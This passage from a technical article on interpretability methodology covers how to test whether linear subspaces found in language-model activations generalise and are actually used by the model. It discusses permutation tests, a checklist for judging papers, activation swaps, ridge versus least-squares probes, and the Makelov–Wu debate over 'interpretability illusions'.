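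Even a full rerun can't account for choices the researcher made after seeing earlier results but left out of the procedure. It also doesn't show what the probe detects. For example, if animal names are shorter than tool names, a probe that detects word length will pass the test.

### From new items to new categories

A good test score means more when the test data differ more from the data used for fitting. *Invariant Atoms* (2026) tests its method on clusters of related texts that were left out of fitting, and reports that reconstruction quality stays at 95% to 98% of its level on the clusters used for fitting. The paper makes no claim about new topics, since the left-out clusters may come from the same broad topics as the others.

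Some results extend to new categories. Gabriel, Olawuyi and colleagues (2026), in *Five Architectures, One Shared Space*, aligned the activations of five language models using eight categories of English text. They tested whether a text's activation in one model lay closest to the same text's activation in another. For commands and lists, which were not used in the alignment, the match was correct 90% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. For mathematical expressions, accuracy was 30%. Prose full of numbers scored 81% and symbolic notation 24%, so unfamiliar symbols seem to explain the low accuracy. These figures are approximate because there were only ten texts of each type.

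A subspace can also fail to cover a new category that sounds closely related to the ones used to build it. *Keep It CALM* (2026) builds a subspace for unsafe content in an image generator from six unsafe categories and measures how well it covers a seventh. The subspace covered the seventh far less well than the other six, and a higher rank didn't close the gap. The unsafe categories had no more in common than unrelated harmless ones.

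For semantic categories, the test could proceed as follows with twelve categories:

1. Assign six categories at random to the selection group and six to the new group.
2. Choose the directions, rank and layer using only items from the selection group, then freeze them, together with any centring and scaling.
3. Project items from the new categories onto the frozen subspace, and compute each new category's centroid from half of its words.
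4. Assign each remaining word to the nearest of the six new centroids, and compute the accuracy.

Labels are used for the new centroids but not for the directions. Animals and birds should be in the same group, because a direction for birds would probably help with animals too. The safest approach is to hold out whole domains and choose new categories that differ from one another about as much as the old ones do.

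The accuracy needs several comparisons, shown here with invented figures for a subspace of rank 8.

| Subspace | Accuracy on six new categories |
|---|---|
| Random, average of many | 40% |
| First eight principal components of the selection items | 62% |
| Chosen on the selection categories | 70% |
| Chosen on the new categories, using their training words | 80% |

The transferred subspace recovers (70 − 40)/(80 − 40) = 75% of the gap between random directions and directions chosen for the new categories. The principal components recover 55% without any labels, so most of the success comes from high-variance directions. Using the category labels raises the score by 8 points, from 62 to 70.

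*A Low-Rank Space Captures Linear Alignment Between LLM and Human Neural Activity* (2026) makes similar comparisons across people instead of categories. It finds directions in a language model's activations that predict listeners' brain activity, then applies them to a new listener. In all three data sets, these directions came close to their best performance with far fewer dimensions than PCA needed. In two of the three, they needed about as many dimensions as directions fitted with the new listener's own data.

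### Twelve categories and 924 assignments

Adding words makes the score for each category more precise, but conclusions about categories in general depend on the number of categories. Suppose the researcher wants to know whether the subspace favours the six categories used to choose it. Each of the twelve gets one score in the frozen subspace, and the test statistic is the selection group's average minus the new group's. If the selection had no effect on the scores, every division of the twelve into two sixes would have been equally likely. There are

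12! / (6! × 6!) = 924

such divisions, so the smallest one-sided p-value is 1/924, or about 0.001. The smallest two-sided value is 2/924, because swapping the groups only reverses the sign of the difference. With eight categories there are 70 divisions and the one-sided minimum is 0.014. With six it is 0.05, and with four it is 0.17, which can never be significant at the 5% level.

Testing several layers quickly reduces this resolution. Holm's method, a common correction for multiple tests, multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests. Over 32 layers, the smallest possible two-sided value becomes 32 × 2/924 ≈ 0.07. The researcher should fix one layer in advance or use the largest difference across all layers as the test statistic.

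A separate test of whether the subspace beats random ones on the new categories has only six differences to use, one per category. If each is equally likely to be positive or negative when the subspace has no advantage, there are 2⁶ = 64 patterns of signs, so the smallest possible one-sided p-value is 1/64, or about 0.016. Drawing 10,000 random subspaces instead of 100 estimates the baseline more precisely but doesn't lower this limit.

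High agreement between models about how categories relate can also be weaker evidence than it looks. Gabriel and colleagues measured whether their models agreed on which of eight categories resemble one another, and found an average correlation of 0.81. Random groupings of the same texts gave 0.63, partly because models agree on simple properties such as word length, so the result was barely significant (p = 0.048). They treated it as marginal and didn't build on it.

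### Reporting all reasonable choices

Readers should know whether the conclusion depends on the settings, even when the test is valid. The researcher can score every combination of settings on the outer data, as long as the headline result comes from a combination fixed in advance or chosen by the inner loop. The table gives invented accuracies at layer 20 for bases taken from three reference layers.

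| Components kept | Reference layer 8 | Reference layer 16 | Reference layer 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–8 | 76% | 84% | 66% |
| 1–16 | 80% | 86% | 69% |
| 1–32 | 81% | 87% | 74% |
| 9–16 | 64% | 61% | 58% |

The twelve results have a median of 75% and range from 58% to 87%, but a paper that reported only the best combination would give just the 87%. The rank makes little difference at reference layer 16, but moving the reference to layer 24 lowers the result by 13 to 18 points for bases that include the leading components. The results all come from the same words, so they aren't independent confirmations. To test them together, the researcher can use their median as the statistic and recompute the whole table after each shuffle.

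For some measurements, the choice of layer hardly matters. In six models for which *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026) gives figures, the best three candidate layers differed by less than 0.015 in the correlation it measures. The layer mattered much more for Yen's probe, whose AUC on one comparison was 0.98 at layer 28 and 0.53 at layer 22. Yen had decided in advance that the probe must beat random directions in at least half of the 21 layers. Before any correction for multiple tests, it did so at two layers on one comparison and at one layer on the other. Yen therefore concluded that the evidence didn't support the claim, although the layer 28 result alone would have suggested that it did.

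The division into folds is another setting to vary. Alve repeated an analysis of smartphone data from 38 people using six different divisions, and the AUC ranged from about 0.62 to 0.82. A researcher testing a probe on 40 words should expect similar instability and report the range across divisions.

### A checklist for judging a paper

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a brain-imaging study where the standard analyses of the time found responses to social emotions in a dead salmon. It warns that probing and other methods can produce equally plausible findings in neural networks with random weights. The list below covers the information a reader needs to rule out such findings. A paper that omits an item may still be correct, but it doesn't answer the question to the right of that item.

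| What to look for | What its absence leaves uncertain |
|---|---|
| All items and templates, with reasons for exclusions | Do the categories separate in general, or only in the items that remained? |
| Token position, centring, scaling and the matrix decomposed | Do the leading directions reflect categories, the mean or an outlier coordinate? |
| The rule for the rank, and accuracy at other ranks | Does the category need k dimensions, or did the rule happen to return k? |
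| A text classifier trained on the same items | Does the probe detect anything beyond vocabulary? |
| Random subspaces, the discarded directions and an untrained model | Is there anything special about this subspace, or about the trained model? |
| Related items kept on one side of every split | Did the probe succeed by recognising near-copies? |
| Directions, rank and layer chosen without the test items | How much of the score comes from selection? |
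| The number of candidates tried, including failures | How lucky could the best one have been? |
| A permutation test that repeats the whole search | Would the same search score as well with meaningless labels? |
| Refitted probes on the full activation, if the paper compares layers | Did the model lose the category, or only move it out of the basis? |
| Categories that played no part in the selection | Does the subspace hold semantic categories in general, or only the ones tested? |
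| The number of categories, and a test that treats them as the unit | Would the conclusion hold for other categories? |
| Results for other ranks, bands and reference layers | Would another reasonable choice reverse the conclusion? |
| An intervention, if the paper claims the model uses the subspace | Does any later component respond to these directions? |

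## Testing whether the model uses the subspace

To test whether the model uses a subspace, a researcher edits the activation within that subspace partway through a run, lets the remaining layers process the edited activation, and compares the output with that of an unedited run.

### Four interventions

Suppose the model completes "A hammer is a kind of" with "tool" and "A dog is a kind of" with "animal". Let h be the activation at the chosen layer and token, μ the mean of the training activations, and V the matrix whose k orthonormal columns span the subspace.

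| Intervention | Edited activation | Controls it needs most |
|---|---|---|
| Project the subspace out | h − VVᵀ(h − μ) | Removing random and high-variance subspaces of rank k; performance on unrelated tasks |
| Keep only the subspace | μ + VVᵀ(h − μ) | Keeping random subspaces and the leading components at rank k |
| Swap coordinates with a source prompt | h + VVᵀ(h(source) − h) | A source from the same category; random subspaces; swapping the whole activation |
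| Add a vector within the subspace | h + αVc | Random vectors of the same length; several strengths; unrelated tasks |

Projecting out replaces an item's coordinates in the subspace with the average coordinates. If the model then no longer prefers "tool" to "animal", the preference depended on something in the subspace. Some researchers set the coordinates to zero instead, which can be a much larger edit. If activations average 20 along a direction and vary by about 1, replacing the coordinate with its mean moves a typical activation by about 1, while setting it to zero moves it by about 20.

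The model may use the subspace even if projecting it out has no effect, because the category may also be present elsewhere in the activation, or other components may take over when the usual ones stop working.

To test whether the subspace contains enough information for the answer, we can keep only the part of the activation in the subspace and replace the rest with its mean over the prompts. The mean still supplies information that all the prompts share, such as the template.

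If the model uses the subspace, replacing the hammer prompt's coordinates with the dog prompt's should make the model output "animal". This specific error is better evidence than a drop in accuracy, because general damage rarely produces the predicted answer.

For the last intervention, c is a list of k numbers, such as the average coordinates of animals minus those of tools. With α = 1, the edit moves the average tool to the average animal within the subspace. Larger values of α can push activations beyond anything that occurs in normal runs. A study should report results at several strengths, because the comparison between parts of a concept direction changed when Acharya and colleagues doubled the strength in their split-injection experiment.

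### Matching rank, size and task

Removing a random subspace of equal rank is a necessary control, but it can be too weak. In 4096 dimensions, ten random directions contain on average 0.24% of an activation's centred squared length. If ten principal components contain 50%, removing them moves the activation about 14 times as far as removing the random directions. The larger effect may then come only from the size of the edit. A second control should therefore move each activation in a random direction by the same distance as the real edit.

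Huang and Hahn (2025), in *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, show how much a subspace's size can influence its measured effect. They split GPT-2's activation space into subspaces, swapped each one in turn, and measured how concentrated the effects were in a few of them. Their measure, the Gini coefficient, is 0 when all subspaces have equal effects and close to 1 when one subspace accounts for the entire effect. In one test, a split along principal components scored 0.66, but the score fell to 0.56 when they divided each effect by the subspace's number of dimensions, and to 0.39 when they divided it by the subspace's variance. The split learned by their own method scored about 0.9 in all three versions.

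Tests on unrelated tasks show whether an edit is specific. If removing the subspace for animals and tools also makes the model worse at arithmetic, the edit has probably damaged the model in general. Swaps within a category provide a similar check. Replacing the hammer prompt's coordinates with those of "saw" should leave the answer unchanged.

### Removing a language subspace

*Beyond Accuracy* illustrates how much information can remain after a projection. The researchers built language subspaces from 7,500 competition problems, each in eleven languages, using two methods. MEAN-SVD decomposes the average activations of the eleven languages, so its rank is at most ten. DIFFPCA subtracts the average over all versions of a problem from each version's activation, scales the result to length 1 and applies PCA. This method allows higher ranks. The main comparison uses rank ten. At one layer per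 model, the researchers also tried ranks 1, 2, 3, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, stopping at ten for MEAN-SVD.

They then removed each subspace from the activations for a different set of 250 school problems. They trained the frozen probe to identify the language from unedited activations, and the retrained probe to do so from edited ones. Both probes used the folds described earlier, which keep all translations of a problem together. The table gives held-out accuracy after removing ten dimensions. Chance is about 9%.

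| Model | Frozen, MEAN-SVD removed | Frozen, DIFFPCA removed | Frozen, high-variance directions removed | Frozen, random directions removed | Retrained, any of these removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35.7% | 44.1% | 36.4% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3-8B | 24.3% | 29.6% | 18.6% | 100% | 100% |
| R1-Distill-7B | 94.6% | 92.5% | 99.2% | 100% | 100% |
| GLM-Z1-9B | 33.7% | 49.4% | 29.1% | 100% | 100% |

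The retrained probes show that the language information was still there after the edit. Their accuracy was at least 99.7% at every layer, rank and strength tested, even with 100 dimensions removed. The frozen probes alone would suggest that the edit removed most of this information from three of the models. Directions with high variance, which the researchers found without language labels, disrupted the frozen probes about as much as the language subspaces did, although the language subspaces look special when compared only with the random control.

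The language information may have survived partly because the subspace was fitted on competition problems and the probes were retrained on school problems. Removing all ten MEAN-SVD directions makes the eleven language averages coincide on the competition problems, so no linear probe could learn to separate the languages there. The retrained probes must have used differences between the language averages that appear on the school problems but not on the competition problems. Someone who wants to erase a category should therefore fit the subspace on items like those in the test.

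Information that survives the edit limits what one can conclude from the model's behaviour. If the output hardly changes, the model may be relying on that information.

The researchers also weakened the language subspace in Qwen2.5-7B's middle layers and strengthened it in the last layers while the model processed the school problems.

| Edit | Correct | In the problem's language | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
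| None | 62.8% | 99.8% | 62.6% |
| Rank 10, highest accuracy | 65.8% | 80.6% | 53.8% |
| Rank 1, highest joint score | 64.5% | 99.3% | 64.2% |

The rank-10 edit gave the highest accuracy, but it made the model switch language in almost a fifth of its answers. Giving the unedited model worked examples in English had a similar effect. On nine of the languages, the examples raised accuracy by 1.8 points but lowered the share of answers in the right language by 65 points. The rank-1 edit looks better, but the researchers picked it from 37 configurations using the same problems they evaluated it on, and they say it needs confirmation on new ones.

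### Keeping eight dimensions of GPT-2

In *Variance Is Not Importance*, Salfati (2026) tested the opposite edit on the smallest GPT-2, which has 768 dimensions, by keeping only the leading principal components in blocks 3 to 8 and measuring perplexity on held-out Wikipedia text. After block 3, two components held 90% of the variance.

| Dimensions kept | Variance kept | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
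| 8 | about 95% | 3,441 |
| 64 | about 99% | 524 |
| 256 | about 99.9% | 145 |
| 768 (unedited) | 100% | 47 |

A perplexity of 47 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 47 equally likely tokens. With eight dimensions, perplexity is 73 times as high. Even discarding the last 0.1% of the variance triples it. A variance threshold is therefore a poor guide to how much of the model's computation a subspace preserves.

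Salfati kept the high-variance directions and removed the others, so the result doesn't show that the high-variance directions are unimportant. Testing that would require removing the first eight components and keeping the remaining 760. Almost any eight dimensions would probably be too few to predict ordinary text from a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. Errors from one block also carry over to the next, which may account for some of the damage. For a study of animals and tools, it would be more informative to keep the subspace at one layer and check whether the model still gives "tool" a higher probability than "animal" after "hammer".

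Salfati also added small amounts of noise along each component and found that the model was about equally sensitive to all of them. The paper defines importance as variance times sensitivity and concludes that importance is spread broadly. But if sensitivity is nearly constant, importance by this definition is about as concentrated as the variance, so the conclusion doesn't follow. The perplexities are better evidence, though they come from only 16 held-out samples.

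### Why an unregularised probe can find an unused direction

A researcher can edit activations along the weight vector of a trained probe instead of editing a whole subspace. *Pretty Linear Liars* (Emneby, Yocum and Allen, 2026) explains why this often fails when the probe is an ordinary least-squares regression.

Take n centred activations and a centred target f, such as a person's year of birth. Because coordinates along different principal components are uncorrelated, the regression can find the weight for each component separately. If zⱼ is item j's coordinate along one component, the weight w minimises

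Σⱼ (wzⱼ − fⱼ)² + λw²

where λ is the strength of the penalty on large weights. Ordinary least squares has λ = 0, and ridge regression has λ > 0. Setting the derivative to zero gives

w = cov(z, f) / (σ² + λ/n)

where σ² is the variance along the component. If a component has nothing to do with the target, its covariance in a finite sample is still not exactly zero. Its typical size is σσ(f)/√n, where σ(f) is the standard deviation of the target. Without a penalty, dividing by σ² gives a weight of about σ(f)/(σ√n), which grows without limit as σ shrinks.

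The table shows this for 8000 items and a target with a standard deviation of 1. The useful component has a correlation of 0.3 with the target, and the other covaries with it only by chance.

| Component | Standard deviation | Covariance | Weight, λ = 0 | Weight, λ = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useful | 2 | 0.6 | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Unrelated | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 1.1 | 0.0001 |

Without the penalty, the unrelated component gets more than seven times the weight of the useful one. This barely affects the predictions, because a weight of 1.1 on a coordinate of about 0.01 changes them by only about 0.01. But it turns the probe's direction almost completely towards the unrelated component.

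Keeping only the leading principal components before fitting has a similar effect to the penalty, because it gives all later components a weight of zero. It also discards any later component that the model uses.

Emneby and colleagues tested the argument on Llama-2-7B with 8000 prompts about people born between 1900 and 1999. They fitted probes for birth year to the layer 8 activations. They then replaced one person's coordinate along the probe's direction with another's and checked whether the model's predicted decade changed to the other person's. For comparison, they used distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction or subspace so that swapping the coordinates along it produces the intended output.

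| Direction | Squared error of the readout | Squared error after the swap | Variance along the direction | Angle to the DAS direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 0.067 | 13.7 | 0.021 | 84.7° |
| Ridge, λ = 10,000 | 0.251 | 7.1 | 3.83 | 26.3° |
| DAS | 0.689 | 6.4 | 8.28 | 0° |

The readout errors are for a standardised target, and the swap errors are in squared decades. The least-squares probe has the lowest readout error, but swapping along its direction gives the same error as not swapping. The ridge direction roughly halves that error and lies much closer to the DAS direction. Its typical error is still 2.7 decades, so one direction gives only partial control.

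The ridge probe gives little weight to the first principal component, which has a variance of 25,570, so ridge regression doesn't simply choose the direction with the most variance. As λ increases, the probe's direction moves closer to the DAS direction and then away from it. Emneby and colleagues therefore recommend choosing λ by the effect of the intervention. They chose it using the same data they report results on, which could make the ridge result look slightly too good. But they compared only about a dozen values, so this choice is unlikely to explain a drop from 13.7 to 7.1.

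The difference in edit size matters more. Two people typically differ 13 times as much along the ridge direction as along the least-squares one, so the least-squares swap hardly changes the activation. The swap fairly tests whether the model uses the natural variation along the direction, but it doesn't show how the model would respond to a larger edit.

On new names, the least-squares probe's readout error rose to 0.38, compared with 0.28 for ridge, so an ordinary test set would have revealed the problem. It would not have done so in a small transformer trained on artificial sequences, where the least-squares probe predicted held-out targets about ten times better than ridge, but steering with it had almost no effect. In the main analysis of that transformer, over 90% of the probe's squared weight lay on one component with a variance of 10⁻¹⁸, which may be little more than rounding error.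 The derivation applies to regression on continuous targets, and Emneby and colleagues leave logistic probes for later work.

### Swapping sums between tasks

An intervention is more convincing if it also works on a task that wasn't used to find the subspace. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) studied how Llama-3.1-8B answers questions such as which month comes six months after August. Earlier work had found that models arrange the months in a circle, which suggests the model might count around it.

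They used DAS to find subspaces of up to eight dimensions for the months task. When they swapped the part of the activation in the starting-month subspace just before the MLP at layer 18, the model almost always gave the predicted answer. For example, inserting that part from a question about October into "two months after April" should produce "December". When they made the swap immediately after the MLP, the success rate was about 80 percentage points lower, which suggests that the MLP had already combined the month with the number.

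They then swapped coordinates between months questions and plain additions. Coordinates from "6 + 8 =" should make a months question return "February", because month 14 is February of the next year. This worked about as often as the model answers months questions correctly without an edit. In the other direction, coordinates from a months question made an addition prompt return the expected sum, or that sum plus 100, in over 60% of cases. The model therefore appears to calculate an ordinary sum first and then convert it into a month.

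The circle of months was easy to find in the leading principal components at the word for the month. At the last token, where the model computes the answer, it wasn't reliably present until layers 22 to 25. A researcher who relied on the clear circle at the month word would probably have inferred the wrong mechanism.

Feucht and colleagues also steered the answers by adding vectors along probe directions trained only on addition, but they had to make the relevant coordinates ten times as large as normal. They suggest that these directions alone may not fully override the later computation.

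### A swap through an inactive pathway

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, argue that a swap can produce the predicted output even if the model doesn't normally use the subspace. They demonstrate this with a network that computes three hidden numbers from an input x:

h = (x, 0, x)

output = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃ = x

The input reaches the output through h₃. The number h₁ varies with the input but is disconnected from the output. The number h₂ could affect the output but is always zero, so it is called dormant.

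Suppose the researcher instead swaps the coordinate along (1, 1, 0)/√2, which combines h₁ and h₂, from an input of 5 into an input of 1. The hidden numbers change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. Swapping h₃ would give the same output, but here h₃ hasn't changed. The difference in h₁ between the two inputs determined the size of the edit, and the edit activated h₂.

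They found a similar effect in the smallest GPT-2. The model had to complete sentences in which Mary and John go to a shop and John gives something to someone. The right answer is "Mary", and the model uses the order of the names to find it. Earlier research had found that the layer 8 MLP contributes little to this task, but DAS still found a direction among its hidden units that seemed to encode the order.

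The MLP has 3072 hidden units and an output of 768 numbers, so at least 2304 dimensions of the hidden space can't affect anything later. Makelov and colleagues split the DAS direction into a part in this disconnected space and a connected remainder, then swapped activations along each part separately. They measured how much each swap reduced the gap between the scores for the right and wrong names. A reduction of more than 100% means the wrong name scores higher on average. For comparison, they ran the same test on a DAS direction in the residual stream, where "connected" means readable by three attention heads that copy the name.

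| What they swapped | MLP hidden units: gap reduced by | Residual stream: gap reduced by |
|---|---|---|
| The DAS direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Its connected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Its disconnected part | 0% | 13.9% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

In the MLP, most of the effect depended on combining the two parts, and swapping the whole activation slightly increased the gap. In the residual stream, all the swaps had similar effects except the swap of the disconnected part. The residual direction had a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the direction the name-copying heads are most sensitive to. Overfitting to particular names can't explain the MLP result, because the test sentences used new names and templates.

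### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They argue that a direction the model uses can have a large disconnected part, because activations vary with the input in directions that the next component ignores. In the small network, the direction of h₃ has 80% of its squared length in the disconnected space. When they swap only its connected part from 5 into 1, the output rises to 1.8 instead of 5, so this test would count the one direction that the network clearly uses as illusory.

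However, their calculation uses the connected part at its original length, about 0.45. A swap along a direction requires a vector of length 1, and rescaling the connected part to that length makes the output 5. The connected part of (1, 1, 0)/√2 also gives 5 when rescaled, because a network with a single output has only one connected direction. The test therefore rejects neither direction in this example and can't tell them apart. Makelov and colleagues call the distinction artificial here, since rotating the hidden numbers would exchange the two directions' roles.

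Wu and colleagues also object to the measure. Swapping the MLP direction changed the predicted name in only 4.2% of cases, which they regard as a failure to find anything. The gap can shrink by a large fraction without changing the answer, as it does when the right name's probability falls from 0.505 to 0.5025 and the gap roughly halves. Makelov and colleagues anticipate this objection, noting that several components often contribute to one signal. In their data, the right name is on average about 33 times as likely as the wrong one, and a reduction of 46.7% lowers that to about 6 times, which is a considerable effect for one direction in one component.

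Wu and colleagues have a stronger objection to another experiment, on factual recall. Makelov, Lange and colleagues trained a separate direction for each pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues point out that such a direction only has to produce one known answer, so it reveals little about how the model stores facts. In the peer-reviewed version of the original paper, Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024) write that the effect seems strongest when a method overfits to a small data set. Atticus Geiger is an author of both this version and the reply.

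The two groups agree on the main measurements but disagree about what the MLP result means. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search, they changed the answer in about 4% of cases with the MLP direction and 70% with the residual one. They think the MLP result reflects how the network distributes information, which interpretability methods should be able to find. Makelov and colleagues expect such directions in almost every MLP that lies between two communicating components, and find it implausible that all those MLPs represent the feature. They also found a direction with an even stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers. This favours their view, since random weights can't have learned to represent the order of names.

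Most subspace probing uses the residual stream, where the risk is smaller. Everything that earlier layers contribute at a token passes through it, and Makelov and colleagues found no direction in GPT-2's residual stream after layer 8 that all later components ignore. A subspace can still combine a direction that separates animals from tools with one that doesn't separate them but can change the answer. Swapping the whole activation is a simple way to check for this. If that has much less effect than swapping the subspace, as in the MLP, the subspace swap has probably activated a pathway that the model doesn't normally use.
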